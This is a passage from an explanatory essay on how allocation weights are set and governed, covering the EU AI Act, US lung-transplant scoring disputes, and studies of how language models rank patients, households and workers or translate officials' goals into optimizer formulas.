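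A survey question about how many places in line a minority-owned business should gain would have produced a number. The city could have put that number into its software without learning that the owners objected to the question.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats several kinds of allocation system as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, those that rank emergency calls or set the order in which ambulances, police and fire crews go out, and those that triage emergency patients. As Nowak notes, the rule on benefits applies to public authorities and those acting for them, so an aid charity that ranks its own clients may fall outside it.

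Developers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce risks, examine their data for bias, keep technical records, test accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies that use such a system must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights. People subject to a decision that significantly affects them can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

These duties concern the process. They would help someone discover that a triage program underestimates a particular group's urgency, as the American spending score did. They do not specify how much urgency should count against expected benefit, so two programs could meet every requirement and still rank the same two patients in opposite orders. American transplant law does not set these weights either, but it does list the considerations they must reflect.

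The Act may also miss some of the systems where weights matter most, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A points formula like the lung score could fall outside the definition, even if the statistical models that predict survival fell inside it. So could a repair schedule based on weights that an engineer typed in.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in 2026 both the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed 2 December 2027 as the new date for these uses.

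### Expertise, legitimacy and the chance to object

Experts are needed to predict the effects of a weight. Few members of the public could have worked out that a 15% weight on distance, instead of 10%, would shorten the median journey by 70 nautical miles and add 9 deaths in a simulation. But experts disagree about whether that trade is worth making, for the same reasons as everyone else. The organ recovery workers who rated efficiency more highly in the lung survey knew more than most people about the burden of long journeys, and would also bear part of it. Their knowledge and their stake in the outcome are reasons to include them in the decision without letting them make it alone.

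Legal authority does not guarantee acceptance. Boston's School Committee and the OPTN's board both had the power to decide, but they met strong opposition from people who learned of their decisions too late to influence them. Before the 2023 score, the lung committee had consulted for two years through surveys, regional meetings and public comment. The board's emergency route postponed public comment until after the vote. By July 2026, when the comment period was about to close, nearly 350 people had objected through a form provided by the Lung Transplant Foundation, and the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation had criticized both the evidence and the procedure. The objectors were self-selected, so their views may not represent those of most patients, but their detailed criticisms can be checked against the published formulas.

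That is a strong practical argument for publishing weights and scales in full. With the formulas, a patient group can calculate who will move down the list before it happens. In Boston, families could compare only their own old and new start times, so they could object to the result but had little means of proposing a better trade-off.

Emergency powers do not always save much time over public consultation. The OPTN corrected the blood-type scale less than seven months after the score's launch, after monitoring showed a clear harm. The emergency change to distance took effect more than five months after the vote, which was long enough to have held the public comment period first. British patients, by contrast, were still waiting at the end of 2025 for a redesign of the liver score that had ranked them since 2018.

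Unlike the liver score, the emergency rule expires twelve months after taking effect unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it following public comment. Supporters of a weight therefore have to defend it again using evidence from its first year, whereas under a permanent rule the patients moved down the list would have to argue for a change.

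## What do language models do when they allocate?

The weights in the lung score and in NICE's severity rules are numbers that anyone can read and dispute. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce a fitting reply, can rank patients without such numbers when asked in plain English. Nobody has written down an objective for it to maximize. Its priorities come from the text it learned from, from further training by its developer, and from the prompt, meaning the instructions and facts a user supplies with each request.

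A prompt usually specifies only some of the priorities needed to choose an allocation. Suppose a manager asks a model to divide the 120 crew-hours between towns A and B "fairly and efficiently". Serving 100 households in A and 10 in B, 60 in A and 30 in B, or 40 in each would all be defensible readings of that instruction. The model will return one of them, and the manager can learn what priorities it reflects only by comparing the model's answers across many cases.

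### More output or equal shares

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), from the technology company Tencent and two universities, used the same two words in their prompt in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*. They tested 20 models, each playing the mayor of a small town who hands out paid jobs to 12 workers. The workers were smaller language models of very different ability, and the jobs were factual questions and mathematics problems. A worker earned a commission for every job it received, whether or not it answered correctly. The test had 63 sequences of 50 jobs, and the same workers tended to do well throughout a sequence.

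The score is return on investment, meaning jobs solved per unit of computing cost, multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of jobs each worker received. The second factor equals 1 when all workers receive the same number of jobs. The researchers also scored some simple rules that need no language model.

| Allocator | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return on investment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
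| Rule: worker with the fewest jobs so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the workers with the highest returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| Best model, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random worker | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Lowest-scoring model, GPT-5 | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

All 20 models achieved higher returns than random assignment but divided jobs less equally, and 15 of them had a lower score. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favour output over equality. That is only part of the explanation, because the models were not very good at raising output either. Their highest return was 69, little more than half that of the second rule in the table. Grok-4 had a lower return and a less equal division of jobs than the rule that always picks the worker with the fewest jobs.

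Some models seem to have relied on reputation. The prompt included a table of the workers' results on standard tests, and the feedback after each job showed how well they were doing. The number of jobs Grok-4 gave each worker correlated at 0.88 with the test results but only 0.26 with the workers' actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76.

The comparison with random assignment also depends on how heavily the score weights equality. Based on the average figures, random assignment would score above all 20 models if the equality term were squared, but below 18 of them if its square root were used. The prompt did not specify which of these scores the models should aim for.

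Small changes to the prompt affected both equality and return. Promising a reward for equal allocations or threatening a penalty for unequal ones raised equality by an average of 0.08 across ten models and lowered the return by 6 or 7 points. Limiting the model to one sentence of reasoning made allocations less equal in eight of nine models but raised the return in only five.

The benchmark does not test whether a model responds to need, because every worker had the same claim to a job and none was hungrier or had waited longer than another. A mayor who gave extra work to the poorest families would lose points for it.

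### Choosing between two patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares nine language models with people on choices between two patients who need the same kidney. In the first test, 14 pairs of patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. When only age or drinking differed, the models usually agreed with most people and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They diverged on dependants, with most people favouring the patient who had more and Claude 3.5 Haiku favouring the one who had fewer.

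A second test combined age, drinking and general health into eight kinds of patient, and 289 people judged every pair. They mostly put age ahead of drinking, but made exceptions when the younger patient both drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Each of these four models behaved like a strict tier system, ranking patients first by a single feature that no committee had chosen.

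On pairs of patients that people find controversial, the models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less weight to time spent waiting. A hospital that replaced human judgment with these models would therefore shift priority from waiting time towards expected benefit, perhaps without noticing.

The models also answered much more uniformly than people did. People departed from their group's most common choice 17.3% of the time, whereas each model departed from its own between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it regularly and the models hardly ever did. Uniformity is not a fault in itself. The lung score also gives the same answer every time, but patients can see why it ranks them as it does, and a board can change it.

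Dickerson and colleagues then tried fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on examples. They fine-tuned four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested whether the models could predict the same people's next ten. Accuracy rose from 54–58% to 69–77%. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because people change their own answers to such questions. But a decision tree reached 78% with the same data. It is a much simpler method that people can inspect, because it consists of yes-or-no questions about the patients.

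The fine-tuned models also learned to choose the coin, but in more than 60% of the cases where they did so, the person had made a choice instead. They missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

### When a patient is partly to blame

In another set of cases, most models left the decision to chance. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 19 configurations. In each story, patient B's smoking, drinking or drug use may have contributed to the illness, and patient A has no such history. The models and the people in an earlier survey gave almost the same average rating for B's responsibility for the behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5.

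People and models disagreed about who should get the kidney. People gave it to patient A in 67.6% of answers. Models using extended reasoning did so in 9.4% and other models in 24.7%. Most of the remaining model answers left the choice to chance. Models also rated deciding on the basis of B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, with an average of 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

The models often chose by chance here, which seems to contradict the earlier study, but the cases differ. In these stories, blame is the only reason to prefer one patient, because the patients are alike in every other respect, including the medical effects of the behaviour. In the earlier study, a patient's drinking could also indicate how well a transplant would go. Changing the wording to "flip a coin" did not change the newer result.

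What B had known also affected the models' answers more than people's, which hardly changed. Without extended reasoning, the models gave the kidney to A in 37.4% of answers when B had known the risk, and in 12.6% when B had no easy way of finding out.

A majority of survey respondents does not settle whether blame should count. Persad and colleagues include lotteries among their allocation principles, and a hospital could reasonably refuse to penalize patients for smoking. However, one model, Llama 4 Scout, chose patient A almost every time, so a hospital that relied on a model's default answers could reverse its position on blame by switching to another supplier's model.

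### Judging one's own share

A model might also decide whether to accept an allocation on behalf of the person who receives it. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions that 150 people had answered about dividing treasure among four pirates. In one, the respondent values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 in total. That is more than an equal quarter ($59), but another pirate's share could still be worth more.

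The seven models in the main comparison gave the same answer as the matched person between 55% and 67% of the time. Most of them were more likely than people to accept an envy-free division, in which nobody prefers another's share, and less likely to accept weaker guarantees of fairness. When a swap would benefit both sides, the models chose it in more than 80% of cases, while people chose it in fewer than half. A substantial share of people made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, but most models never did.

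A strict fairness standard can hurt the person the model represents. Ten objects often can't be divided without some envy, so an agent that insists on an envy-free division may turn down an offer its client would have accepted. The standard also changed with the wording of the question. DeepSeek-R1's answers counted 25% of shares as fair when it was asked whether the share was acceptable, and 46% when it was asked whether to swap. People's answers counted 73% and 31% as fair.

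Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. One model improved mainly by copying the most common human answer, and another became much less accurate on the swap questions. The study covers only judgments about one's own share, and none of its pirates has a greater need than the others.

### When the prompt describes need

Homeless services in St. Louis officially put the most vulnerable households first. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked eight models which household in each of ten pairs should get transitional housing, the longer and more intensive form of help. The prompt mentioned household need and limited resources but did not say how to weigh them. When the models saw only the predicted risk that each household would become homeless again, seven favoured the household with the lower risk, the opposite of the city's priority, and GPT-3.5 favoured the one with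 the higher risk.

The same study used real questionnaires from 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. To keep these records private, the researchers ran two small models on their own computers. Each model compared pairs of households, and a separate procedure combined the comparisons into a ranking. Agreement between these rankings and the official vulnerability scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.22, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Agreement between two runs of the same model on the same data was only 0.03 to 0.48, so a household's place in the ranking depended heavily on which run was used.

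The official scores are a flawed standard. Critics have found bias in them, and for families and young people the scores predicted who received intensive help only slightly better than chance. But the same answers always get the same score.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) adds emergency triage and separates two kinds of inconsistency. In the first, a model puts patient A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, so no ranking can fit all three answers. With five patients, at most five of the ten possible groups of three can be circular. The coefficient of consistency is one minus the ratio of circular groups to the maximum possible, so one circular group among five patients gives 0.8.

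The second kind appears when two runs produce different rankings, even if neither contradicts itself. Of three small models, Llama had the fewest circular groups on all four sets of data, while Qwen gave the most stable rankings from run to run but had the most circular groups on three of the four. Before using a model, an agency can check for circular answers on a random sample of about 30 cases, which should contain about the same share of circular groups as the full list. A ranking can pass both tests and still be wrong, as sorting patients by surname would.

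Larger models also made mistakes when asked to identify need. In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) asked search-enabled versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to distribute 1,000 lead-testing kits within each of three American cities. They compared the answers with their own priority score, which combines the rate of high lead levels, the share of untested children and reliance on public health insurance. Accuracy averaged 0.46, and the best system, ChatGPT 5 Deep Research, reached 0.66. The models often missed places with the highest lead levels, used outdated figures, or gave general descriptions of a neighbourhood more weight than its data. Some of the disagreement could come from weighting insurance differently, but using outdated figures is an error under any weighting.

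Gibson, Crosse and colleagues found in *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) that even when the prompt states the medical facts exactly, the effect of other information can depend on how the software presents the case. In their main comparison, patient A has an 85% chance of successful treatment and patient B has 82.5%. Success would give either of them about 20 quality-adjusted life years, so the expected gains are 17 and 16.5 years. The model divides priority between them as percentages, then answers again after receiving one more fact, such as that B comes from a lower-income background.

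In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others it started afresh. The researchers tested four models with eight added facts each. In 16 of the 32 combinations, the added fact shifted priority by significantly different amounts in the two setups. The shift towards B was larger when the model could see its first answer in 11 of those 16, and larger when it started afresh in the other five. A points formula would add the same number of points for low income in both setups.

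### How current the tested models are

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies. The 20 models in the benchmark date from March to September 2025. By April 2026, OpenAI had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, Anthropic from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7, and Google from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three have released stronger models since then. The kidney study included older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the St. Louis rankings came from models that were small even at the time of the study.

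The unstable rankings are probably the most outdated finding, since Pokharel and colleagues cite evidence that weaker models contradict themselves more often. Disagreements with people over values may last longer. In the treasure study, the newest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, agreed with people 61% of the time, while the much smaller Phi-4 agreed 67% of the time. In the study of blame, whose newest models date from April 2026, extended reasoning brought most models' ratings of responsibility closer to people's, but not their kidney decisions. A more capable model may follow a stated priority more reliably, but when the prompt leaves the priority out, the model still has to supply one.

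### Using a model to write the objective

A language model can instead help people state their priorities and leave the allocation to an ordinary optimizer. Kong, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe this arrangement in *Generative AI for Social Impact*. An official explains the goals in ordinary language, and the model turns them into objective terms and constraints. A solver finds the best plan, while the model runs simulations and revises the formulas until the plan meets the requirements. The official then chooses among a few plans that reflect different readings of the instructions.

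One of their examples is an instruction to favour rural districts with many home births when upgrading health posts. An optimizer can represent that as a priority weight, a floor or a reserve, and the resulting plans would differ. But each version would be a few lines that the health ministry could read before building began.

Translation can go wrong in ways that are easy to overlook. Kong and colleagues illustrate a translated objective with the formula

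reward = engaged + 3 × (lowest or second-lowest education level).

Suppose a phone-based health programme uses the formula to decide which of two mothers to call. A call would raise the chance of staying in the programme by 10 percentage points for a mother with little schooling and by 20 for a mother with more. If the optimizer adds up the reward over everyone enrolled, the total includes the 3 points for low education whoever gets the call, because a call doesn't change anyone's schooling. The formula would then give the mother with little schooling no priority, and the other mother would get the call.

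If the optimizer counts only the people it calls, the 3 points outweigh any possible gain in engagement, so the less educated mother always comes first. If her engagement instead had a weight of 3, her gain would count as 0.3 against the other mother's 0.2, and she would get this call. The other mother would come first only when a call would help her more than three times as much.

Such a mistake would affect everyone in the programme, whereas the errors of a model that allocates directly can vary from case to case. It is also easier to find, because someone can read the formula or run it on two invented mothers and see who gets the call. Checking a model that allocates directly takes many repeated trials, and the reasons it writes may not identify what changed its answer. An optimizer with fixed inputs and a fixed rule for ties also gives the same plan each time, so a person who loses out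 can ask to see the calculation.

A language model used as a translator can still introduce its own priorities. If the manager in the storm example says only that town B should come first where possible, the model has to choose a number. Weighting B's households by 1.5 would change nothing, while weighting them by 3 would restore power to 30 more households in B and leave 60 more in A without it. The last step guards against this if the official sees plans that differ substantially. For the storm, the plans could restore power to 100 households in A and 10 in B, 70 and 25, 60 and 30, or 40 and 40, each listed with the number of households that would stay without power.

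The optimizer will also sacrifice whatever the official forgot to mention, as one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. A model that reads the case notes might detect that a patient is the only carer for three children, even if the formula doesn't include that fact. An agency could combine the two by using the formula to set the order and the model to flag such cases for a person to review.

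Kong and colleagues build systems of this kind and argue for them, but their paper doesn't report how often the translations are wrong. An agency could measure this before relying on such a system by giving the model written priorities for which its analysts already have a correct formula, then comparing the plans that the two formulas produce on past cases.
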